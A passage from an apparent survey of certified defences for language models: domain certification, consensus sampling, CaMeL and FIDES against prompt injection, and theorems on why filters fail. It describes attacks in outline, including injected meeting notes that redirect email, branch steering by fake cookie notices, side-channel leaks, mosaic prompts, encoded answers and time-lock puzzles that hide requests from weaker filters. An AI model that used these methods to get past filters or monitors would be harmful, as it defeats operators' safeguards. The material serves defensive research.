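
Suppose *k* = 3 and *T* = 5, and a jailbreak gets the health chatbot's main model to write 20 tokens of tax-fraud advice. In this example, with invented probabilities, the main model gives each token a probability of 0.5, and the guide, trained only on medical text, gives each one 0.01. The ratio is 50 per token, which is over the limit of 2³ = 8, so the program rejects the answer. It would accept a medical answer whose tokens have a probability of 0.5 under the main model and 0.2 under the guide, because the ratio is 2.5. The probability that the system outputs this exact tax-fraud answer is at most 5 × 2⁶⁰ × 0.01²⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻²².

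A stronger jailbreak doesn't help the attacker, because it makes the main model more likely to write the forbidden text, which raises the ratio. The text would be accepted only if the prompt gave the text's tokens an average probability of 0.08 or less, and the main model would then almost never write it.

The bound is weak for short texts. With the same figures, the bound for a three-token forbidden answer is 5 × 0.08³, or about 0.26%. If the guide's average probability per token is above 1/8, the bound exceeds one at any length, so it guarantees nothing.

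### Tests on three subjects

Emde and colleagues built three test systems.

| Permitted subject | Main model | Size of guide | Off-subject texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and others |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | News on other subjects, film reviews and others |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

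They set *k* so that each system rejected 10% of permitted texts. At that setting, 95% of the off-subject texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three systems.

Any particular long text is improbable, which makes that figure less impressive. If each token in a 128-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Emde and colleagues therefore also compared each bound with the probability that the main model would write the same text in reply to an ordinary prompt. In the medical system, the median bound was about 10²⁴ times smaller than that probability.

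The results varied much more for off-subject answers that the main model had written itself. At the same 10% rejection rate, the median bound was 10³³ times smaller than the probability the main model gave an answer without an attack. But for a tenth of the answers, the bound was at least 10⁸ times larger than that probability, so the certificate did not rule out an attack making those answers far more likely.

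The medical system sorted texts best at *k* = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of off-subject texts and 1% of permitted ones. A lower *k* gives tighter bounds but rejects more permitted answers. Certifying the whole off-subject collection at *ε* = 10⁻⁵ with a single try required a lower *k*, at which the system rejected 15% of permitted answers.

Emde and colleagues measured the effect on usefulness with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and VALID accepted the benchmark's own written answer. The score was 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a certificate at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

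VALID did much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. It scored 14.1% at *ε* = 10⁻¹⁰ and 37.1% even at *ε* = 1, where the bound guarantees nothing. With a looser threshold it reached 65%, so most of the loss came from rejected answers. Emde and colleagues attribute this to the guide's training on PubMedQA, whose answers look different from MMLU's. A real service would have the same problem whenever good answers differ in style from the guide's training data.

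Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the rejection rate for permitted answers at most thresholds, while making the bound only five times larger.

### One text or many

For an operator who handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden answer per year, Emde and colleagues recommend a certificate at about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests per second is about 315 million per year, so any particular forbidden text would appear at most 0.3 times per year on average. But the certificate bounds each text separately, so if *F* contains 1,000 texts, it allows up to 315 forbidden answers per year.

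Harmful advice can take far more than 1,000 forms. In the invented example, suppose that 13 tokens would work equally well at each of the 20 positions, and that the guide gives each a probability of 0.01. There are 13²⁰ versions of the advice. Each has a bound of about 6 × 10⁻²², but the bounds add up to about 11. Since a probability can't exceed one, a total bound of 11 doesn't rule out a prompt that produces some version of the advice every time. An attacker could try to exploit this by getting the main model to vary its wording so much that each version is improbable enough to pass.

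Emde and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the whole set would require adding up the bounds for all its texts. They consider this impractical because the set is enormous and hard to describe precisely, so they certify the worst single text instead.

### Why the subject must be narrow

VALID depends on the guide giving permitted texts much higher probabilities than forbidden ones. Medical answers and tax advice use different words, so a small model can easily tell them apart. A general assistant must discuss chemistry, medicine and programming, so its guide would have to train on all three. The guide would then give fairly high probabilities to dangerous chemistry too, because it uses much the same vocabulary as a chemistry lesson. A threshold strict enough to block the dangerous text would also block many of the lessons.

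The guide's score also can't depend on the question, so details about igniting fireworks material would get the same score whether the request sounded neutral or suspicious.

This can cause mistakes even in a narrow service. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often to file a tax report. The guide would give that answer the same score if the user had asked how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers.

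They also expect the guide to confuse similar sentences with opposite meanings, and conclude that VALID can "shush" a model but probably can't align it. It can help keep a health chatbot from giving tax advice, but the chatbot may still give bad medical advice.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a related bound to prevent a model from reproducing copyrighted text. Its strictest version limits each token's probability to a set multiple of that token's probability under a safe model. The safe model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so the limit takes context into account, but a prompt that makes the safe model more likely to produce a text also raises the limit for that text. The approach suits copyright better than jailbreaks because a protected passage has fairly definite wording, while harmful advice can be reworded freely.

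### Agreement between several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a bound that covers a whole set of harmful answers. The method needs several models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, though nobody has to know which ones.

1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to that answer.
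3. Return the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest values divided by the average of all the values.
4. Otherwise, try again. After *R* rounds, decline the request.

In each round, the probability of proposing a given answer is the average over all the models. Step 3 divides by the same average, so the two cancel, and the round returns the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest values. That can't be more than the average over the *s* safe models. Adding this up over every answer in a harmful set *U*, and over *R* rounds, gives

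Pr[the answer is in *U*] ≤ *R* × (the average probability of *U* under the *s* safest models).

Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, and the third always gives one. With *s* = 2 and *R* = 10, the chance of a harmful answer is at most one in 100,000. Unlike VALID's bound, this bound doesn't grow with the number of ways to word the answer. It also holds for every set *U*, so nobody has to define "harmful" to run the method.

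The method declines often if the safe models rarely agree on the probability of an answer. Kalai and colleagues measure this agreement, or overlap, by adding up the lowest probability that any safe model gives each possible answer. If the overlap is at least 0.2 for two safe models out of three, the method declines at most 0.9ᴿ of the time with R rounds, which is 35% for ten rounds and about 1% for 44. But for ordinary language models, the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer.

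Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts. One of the three image sources secretly encoded a made-up credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned one of those pictures, and with four rounds it never declined. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12% (at 95% confidence). The other two sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly and the test avoided the method's main difficulty.

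The bound holds for every prompt, but its size depends on how safe the models are on that prompt. If a universal jailbreak gives each safe model a 20% chance of answering harmfully, the bound for ten rounds is 200%, which guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that many jailbreaks work across models. They expect the method to be more useful against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, because the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in several models.

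### Certificates for whole conversations

Other researchers certify how often a model fails on prompts or conversations drawn at random from a stated source. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* presents C3LLM, a framework that defines a probability distribution over sequences of questions and bounds the probability that a conversation drawn from it produces a catastrophic answer. For example, if 10 of 50 sampled conversations produced one, the true failure rate would be between about 10% and 34% (at 95% confidence).

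The lower end of such an interval can prove that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates whether a model is risky on each of 300 sampled prompts per task. For secure programming, it certifies that every model tested is risky on at least 27% of such prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B on at least 46%. *Lumos* (2025) samples 50 jailbreaks for each of ten prompts. For three of those prompts, its upper bound on the probability that Qwen3 4B answers safely is 21%. But some of its intervals are too wide to be useful, such as the one from 4% to 95% for one prompt on Llama 3.2 3B.

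Long conversations are especially hard to certify as safe. If a model is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of staying safe at each turn, multiplying these bounds over 20 turns guarantees only a 36% chance that the whole conversation stays safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) reduces this loss by grouping similar conversation states and using patterns in how the safety margin changes between turns.

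*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a statistical certificate with a defence that works while the model writes. A separate classifier checks each claim in the answer, and the program deletes and rewrites any claim that looks unsafe. Kang and colleagues run the system on a sample of prompts to calculate an upper bound on its risk. The classifier also supplies the risk scores for this calculation, so a harmful answer that it mistakes for a safe one doesn't count towards the bound.

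These statistical guarantees apply only if future prompts come from the same source as the sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies models that judge whether answers are safe, but the developer must recalculate the guarantee after changing the answering model, its system prompt or the mix of prompts. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, so a model can have a very low certified failure rate on sampled prompts and still fail every time on a particular jailbreak.

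## CaMeL: a guarantee from the design of the system

Domain certification and consensus sampling limit what language models will write. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. CaMeL's design assumes that an attacker can fool any model that reads his text, so the rest of the system limits what a fooled model can do. Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on CaMeL, had also worked on the 2020 re-test that broke thirteen image defences. CaMeL protects against prompt injection but not against jailbreaks, and Nasr and colleagues left it out of their re-test.

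### One request, two models

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model reads web pages, messages and files but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the text that the quarantined model reads or writes. It refers to the quarantined model's output by a label, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software later replaces the label with the text.

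Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can get that model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the user's plan but sends the document to the attacker.

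In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of the Python language. For this request, the program might be:

```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name    = ask_quarantined("document Bob requested", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
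```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program.

1. It carries out each line in turn, calling the tools and passing text to the quarantined model. The program can require an answer in a particular form, such as an email address.
2. It attaches tags, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities, to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so *address* carries the tags of *notes*.
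3. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. The policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient who is allowed to read the attachment.

If the attacker has put his own address in the notes, the interpreter finds that the recipient came from an untrusted source and blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. Bob's real address comes from the same notes, so the system may have to ask the user to approve that too, unless the policy lists it as trusted. An instruction in the notes to forward all the user's emails would have no effect, because the quarantined model can't send anything and no line of the program forwards emails.

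### The guarantee and its assumptions

Whatever text the untrusted sources contain, every action the system takes is a call in the program that the privileged model wrote from the request alone, and the policy permits that call. The certificate's probability of failure, *δ*, is zero.

The privileged model writes the program before the system reads any untrusted data, so the data can't change the program. The interpreter checks every call against the policy, so no call can break it. This proof doesn't require either model to recognise an attack.

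CaMeL's guarantee holds however many times an attacker tries, whereas a trained model is more likely to fail with repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

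The assumptions, *H*, are that the interpreter works correctly, that the tags are accurate and that the user's request is genuine. Narisetty and colleagues consider the tags the weakest part of such systems. If a user pastes text from a malicious web page into the request, the system treats that text as trusted and the privileged model reads it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An attacker can still change the content of a permitted action. If the notes name the wrong document and Bob is allowed to read it, every check passes and Bob gets the wrong document. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the page's author can make the summary false, so the hidden praise for a frying pan in the recipe example would get through. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly state that they do not aim to prevent such attacks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a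 summary could also pass an attacker's instruction on to the user, who might then carry it out.

Secrets can also leak through side channels, which reveal information without sending it directly. In an example from Tallam and Miller, a program reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. The page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests, although no request contains it. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which uses an error that the attacker triggers. If a program stops only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who can see whether the next step happened learns something about the secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the policy check can also leak information, because whether it blocks an action may depend on private data.

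The policy may be wrong. If it lets the assistant send any file to anyone in the company, CaMeL will enforce that rule, and an attacker inside the company can exploit it. Someone also has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

### Results and costs

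Sources cite different completion rates for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller cited 67% in July 2025. Narisetty and colleagues cite 77% with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended system. They also report that no injections of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The 77% figure probably comes from a revised version of the CaMeL paper.

Other researchers have found CaMeL about as secure as its inventors reported but much less useful. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) measured a completion rate of 59.8%, ranging from 25% to 75% across AgentDojo's four simulated environments. *DRIFT* (2025), *Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) each present a competing defence and compare it with CaMeL.

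| Test | Attacks that succeed with CaMeL | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's inventors (later figures) | 0% | 84% | 77% |
| *DRIFT* | 0% | 48.3% | 35.4% |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | over 80% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0% (of 629) | – | 29.9% |

These tests used different models and sometimes adapted versions of the software, and the inventors of a rival defence have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. But the differences are also plausible because CaMeL's privileged model must write a complete, working program without seeing any of the data. The test in *DRIFT* used GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than o3. AgentDojo may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, reports that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defence tested than without any defence.

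CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o. In the *DRIFT* test, total token use rose about sevenfold, from 0.82 million to 6.09 million.

Users also have to approve actions that the policy doesn't settle. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk of "user fatigue", in which people who see constant requests start to approve everything. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag. Completion rates and token counts don't measure this burden, so Narisetty and colleagues want tests to record how often a system requests approval. Relying on approval also weakens the guarantee, since an attacker who can't get past the interpreter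 may still persuade the user.

### Information-flow control at Microsoft

In computer security, tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go is called information-flow control. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied it to agents in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The first is *T* for trusted or *U* for untrusted, and the second is the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

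readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

the people who may read both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two. One policy allows an important action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows a message only if all its recipients are permitted readers.

CaMeL plans the whole task in advance, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time. Choosing one action at a time helps when the next step depends on what the assistant finds, as in "check my emails for a meeting request, and if there is one, add it to my calendar". FIDES hides the emails from the planning model and has a quarantined model read them and return only yes or no. A malicious email can still produce a false "yes", but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction such as "send my files to this address", so the policy can let the planning model act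 on the answer.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to see it. An observer may still learn something about that data from the agent's choice and order of tool calls. Preventing this would require banning almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

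In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES with its policies off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the data was not enough by itself. With the policies on, none succeeded. The benchmark's automatic check counted three, but the researchers examined the reported successes by hand and found that the check sometimes counts actions that the policy had blocked or deliberately allowed. Such errors could also explain some of the small non-zero rates in other tests of CaMeL.

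Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks. Enforcing the same policies reduced this to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. FIDES completed more tasks with stronger models, rising on travel tasks from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1, an early reasoning model. Some failures were intentional, because many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

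### Design patterns for agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) describes six patterns for building agents, based on the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any harmful action. CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern, and Willison's two-model design is another of the six. The other four are simpler.

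- **Action selector.** The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan-then-execute.** The model lists its actions before it reads any untrusted data. The data can change the content of an email but can't add another email.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model reads each document and returns something very limited, such as whether it is an invoice. A malicious document can then affect only its own answer.
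- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's message once it has worked out what to look up, so the message can't influence the wording of the reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose design patterns that limit what an agent can do, and apply them to ten specific products, including a booking assistant and a tool for screening CVs.

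### Extensions and attacks since 2025

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to see it. Instead, the planner writes a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a request to accept cookies. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

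Untrusted data can't add a branch to such a program, but it can influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The program includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website without departing from the plan. It is hard to write a policy against this because a click, unlike sending an email, has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model, and designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in both.

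Other researchers have extended the proofs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a way to verify a plan before it runs, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with injections that spread between agents. *The LLMbda Calculus*, however, argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES has a sound guarantee for the full range of programs agents write.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used proof-checking software to verify a more precise guarantee about leaks. An assistant that answers meeting requests must reveal when its user is free, so a rule against revealing anything private would make it useless. Dongol compares the assistant with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys the text it reads. The real assistant is secure if an injection can't reveal anything that an outsider couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

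The main theorem concerns an agent that permanently loses certain tools when it first reads untrusted data. If those include every tool an injection could call, the agent is secure by this definition, whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on a secret. It covers only leaks, not other harms such as deleting a file. Losing tools also limits what the agent can do. For example, an assistant that loses its email tool when it reads a message can't reply to that message.

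Dongol also found that approvals can leak private data. If a user approves sending one email but the approval doesn't specify the text, an injection can use up the approval by sending private data first. Approving the exact text prevents this, but someone who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text. If it does, the injected email goes out one step early.

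Researchers have done less to attack these systems than to extend them. *AutoDojo* (2026) optimised its injections, but they succeeded against CaMeL less than 10% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one handwritten attack on a small model and warn that a stronger attack might do better. In principle, Progent is also easier to attack than CaMeL, because a language model writes its permissions.

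Adoption depends partly on how much of an existing product a company has to change. Progent can sit between an agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires a company to rebuild the agent. Narisetty and colleagues also mention a deployed form of FIDES that treats unlabelled data as trusted. The proof still holds for that system, but one missing label can make the proof's assumptions false.

### Why the method doesn't stop jailbreaks

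CaMeL classifies text as trusted or untrusted by its source, without needing to understand the content. An email from a stranger is therefore untrusted however it is worded. In a jailbreak, though, the attacker is the user. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) notes that a jailbreak request passes a check on its source, because the user is entitled to give the system instructions. CaMeL's privileged model would treat the jailbreak as a trusted request and might write a program to carry it out.

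To stop it, the system would have to judge what the request means. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) argues that developers can guarantee where data may flow, but that no general procedure can guarantee a correct judgement of whether an action is dangerous. In one of Yin's tests, a model under adaptive attack proposed a harmful action in 53.3% of cases. A simple gate blocked all of these actions because the system had no record that the user had confirmed them. The gate works without judging the action, but it would not stop a malicious user, who could confirm the action.

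A prompt injection usually needs an action to do harm, such as sending a file, and CaMeL's interpreter can check every action. But someone who jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon needs only a written answer. CaMeL lets the assistant show text to its user, and controlling where that text goes doesn't help when the user is the attacker.

A developer could treat the user as untrusted too, and this works for a narrow product. With the action-selector pattern, the mathematics tutor could choose only from hints that a teacher had already written. If none of the hints contained an answer, no message from a pupil could make the tutor reveal one. But the tutor could no longer explain anything the teacher hadn't foreseen. The pattern therefore doesn't suit a general assistant, which has to write new text in response to what its user asks.

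## Proofs that some defences cannot exist

Each certified defence so far covers only some changes to a prompt, works only for a narrow subject, or controls actions but not answers. Other researchers have proved that some defences can't work. Their theorems also depend on assumptions that real systems don't always satisfy.

### Long prompts and small probabilities

Refusal training makes harmful answers rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions this isn't enough, because a long enough prompt makes the rare behaviour likely again. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

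*P* = *α* *P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊.

*P*₋ is a badly behaved source, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Such a mixture is plausible because models learn from text by both kinds of writer.

A prompt *s* changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating odds on new evidence:

odds of the bad source after *s* = *α*/(1 − *α*) × *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*).

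If the bad source is ten times as likely as the good one to produce the prompt, the odds rise tenfold. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources never become alike. However much text the bad source has already produced, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for its next sentence averages more than some fixed number *β*. Each sentence then typically multiplies the odds by at least *e*^*β*.

Suppose the odds start at one in a million and *β* = 1, so each sentence multiplies them by *e*, or about 2.72. The odds are about 1.2 to 1 after 14 sentences and almost 500 to 1 after 20. If training had made the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only seven more sentences to reach the same odds.

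The theorem gives each sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It assumes that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. Then for any small *ε* there is a prompt of about

(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4) sentences

after which the model's next sentence scores below *γ* + *ε* on average. With the figures above and *ε* = 0.1, that is 18 sentences. The proof builds the prompt from the bad source's own sentences, since those raise the odds by the required amount.

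Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common defences. If the developer puts safety instructions before the user's message, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system writes *n* replies and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (ln *n*)/*β* more sentences, or about five for 100 replies when *β* = 1. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker must write more to outweigh them.

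### How well the mixture fits real models

Because nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the ordinary chat version. The chat version began to behave badly after about three sentences, and a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that *β* was five times larger for the chat version than for the model before safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

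These tests measured attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, one sentence at a time. The theorem guarantees only that the model's next sentence will show the bad behaviour, whereas a person who wants help with a weapon needs a long and accurate answer.

The assumption about *β* is also stronger than it may seem. It requires the model to contain a bad source that stays distinct for as long as the prompt continues, and a standard language model may not, even though it gives every possible text some probability above zero. If the difference between the sources shrinks as the text grows, the attacker may need a much longer prompt, or no prompt may work.

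The theorem also concerns a model without other safeguards. The prompts it relies on consist of text that a badly behaved writer would produce and a well-behaved one wouldn't, and a classifier can learn to recognise it. A filter on the output can reduce the probability of a particular reply to exactly zero, as the filter that blocks digits does for the mathematics tutor.

### Why no filter is right about every program

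Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *LLM Censorship* whether a filter could always tell if a text's meaning is harmful. They began with programs, because language models write code and some users want malicious code.

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that every question about what programs do is undecidable unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete its user's files. For any program *Q*, we could write a second program that runs a harmless simulation of *Q* and deletes the files if and only if *Q* finishes. We could then find out whether *Q* ever finishes by running the checker on the second program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *Q*.

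Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and limited reply length. There are only finitely many replies of up to 1,000 tokens, so in principle a table could list the right verdict on each, and the theorem doesn't rule out a perfect filter for them. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ entries, too many to build.

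Undecidability also allows a guardrail whose only mistakes are blocking safe programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. It proves that no guardrail can be both, but one that blocks everything is sound, and so are some less drastic ones. For example, Linux checks small programs that users load into the core of the operating system and rejects any that it can't show to be safe, including some safe ones. As the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) suggests, a sound guardrail that works by fixed rules will always block some safe programs.

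*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) states that if a model can produce any text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and allows all others exists if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable. This limit also applies when the filter is another language model. The paper adds that "none of this shows that guardrails are ineffective".

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to whole AI systems and concludes that nobody can verify their alignment in general. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every system. A developer can still design a particular system so that a proof is possible, as with CaMeL's interpreter.

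### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues proved a second theorem that does apply to texts of limited length. They assume that the model can encode its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that an encoded harmful text is still harmful if the user can decode it. A filter that is given only the output, and not the code, must then block everything or nothing.

The reason is that any forbidden text can be encoded as any permitted one, so a permitted text might be a harmful message in disguise. For example, if a pupil has arranged for "Well done" to mean "42", a tutor who says it gives away the answer.

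Under this argument, every text that might be harmful counts as harmful, but a filter can instead estimate how likely a harmful meaning is and accept a small risk. The user also has to be able to specify the code, and anyone who assigns complete weapon instructions to "Well done" must already have those instructions. A general-purpose cipher doesn't require that knowledge, but its output usually looks strange enough for a filter to detect.

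Glukhov and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't cover filters that read the request along with the reply, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### Harmful answers from harmless parts

An attacker may not need a forbidden answer at all. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, the user collects permitted answers *e*₁, …, *eₙ* and combines them into a forbidden text

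*w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*),

where *S* is the way the parts fit together. Their example is a malicious program whose separate functions all have ordinary uses. If the user requests each part in a new conversation, a filter that judges conversations separately never sees the whole. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fiction, where several robots that may not harm people each carry out an innocent-looking step in a poisoning.

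In the extreme case, the system can give only two replies, as when the mathematics tutor may say only "yes" or "no". A pupil can still find any whole number below 64 with six questions by asking about each binary digit of the answer. Extracting a text of 1,000 characters this way would take about 8,000 questions, at eight binary digits per character, and the model would have to base every reply on exactly the same text. Glukhov and colleagues thought GPT-4 would struggle to do this reliably.

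The method helps only a user who knows which parts to request and how to combine them. If the parts are single letters, anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. Larger parts help more, so an expert who lacks a few parts gains much more than a novice who doesn't know what the parts are. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers must assess this risk case by case.

A monitor that compares conversations, like the one for distributed cyberattacks, can look for the combination *S* as well as harmful parts, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or companies.

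The cautious solution is to allow only inputs and outputs from an approved list. The provider could then, in principle, check every combination, although there might be far too many. The system would be little more than a large lookup table. For general use, Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, as in computer security. Shumailov later helped to develop CaMeL, which uses such access controls.

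### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies usually make filters much smaller than the models they protect. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) explains that a filter has to decide quickly and with little computation, while the model can reason at length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can allow attacks that no fast filter can detect.

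Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder after dividing by *n*. To find it, a solver starts with *r*, squares it *t* times and takes the remainder after each step. The number *n* is the product of two primes that only the puzzle's creator knows, and these give the creator a shortcut.

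For example, let *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives the solution, 16. The creator knows that subtracting multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent doesn't change the result. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the creator calculates 2⁴ = 16 immediately. With very large primes and a very large *t*, the creator still has little work, while everyone else must apparently do all the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, but decades of experience support the assumption.

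The theorem applies to any model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. If these puzzles are secure, there exist an altered model and a source of adversarial prompts with the following properties.

- The altered model treats innocent prompts exactly as the original would, with rare exceptions.
- An adversarial prompt makes the altered model respond almost exactly as the original would to a chosen harmful request.
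- No filter that runs much faster than the altered model can reliably distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof relies on the random choices involved in writing a prompt, such as choosing between two equally suitable words. Ball and colleagues make these choices using a puzzle that looks like random numbers. The resulting prompt reads like any other, but it contains a hidden request that can be read only by solving the puzzle, which the altered model has enough time to do but the filter doesn't.

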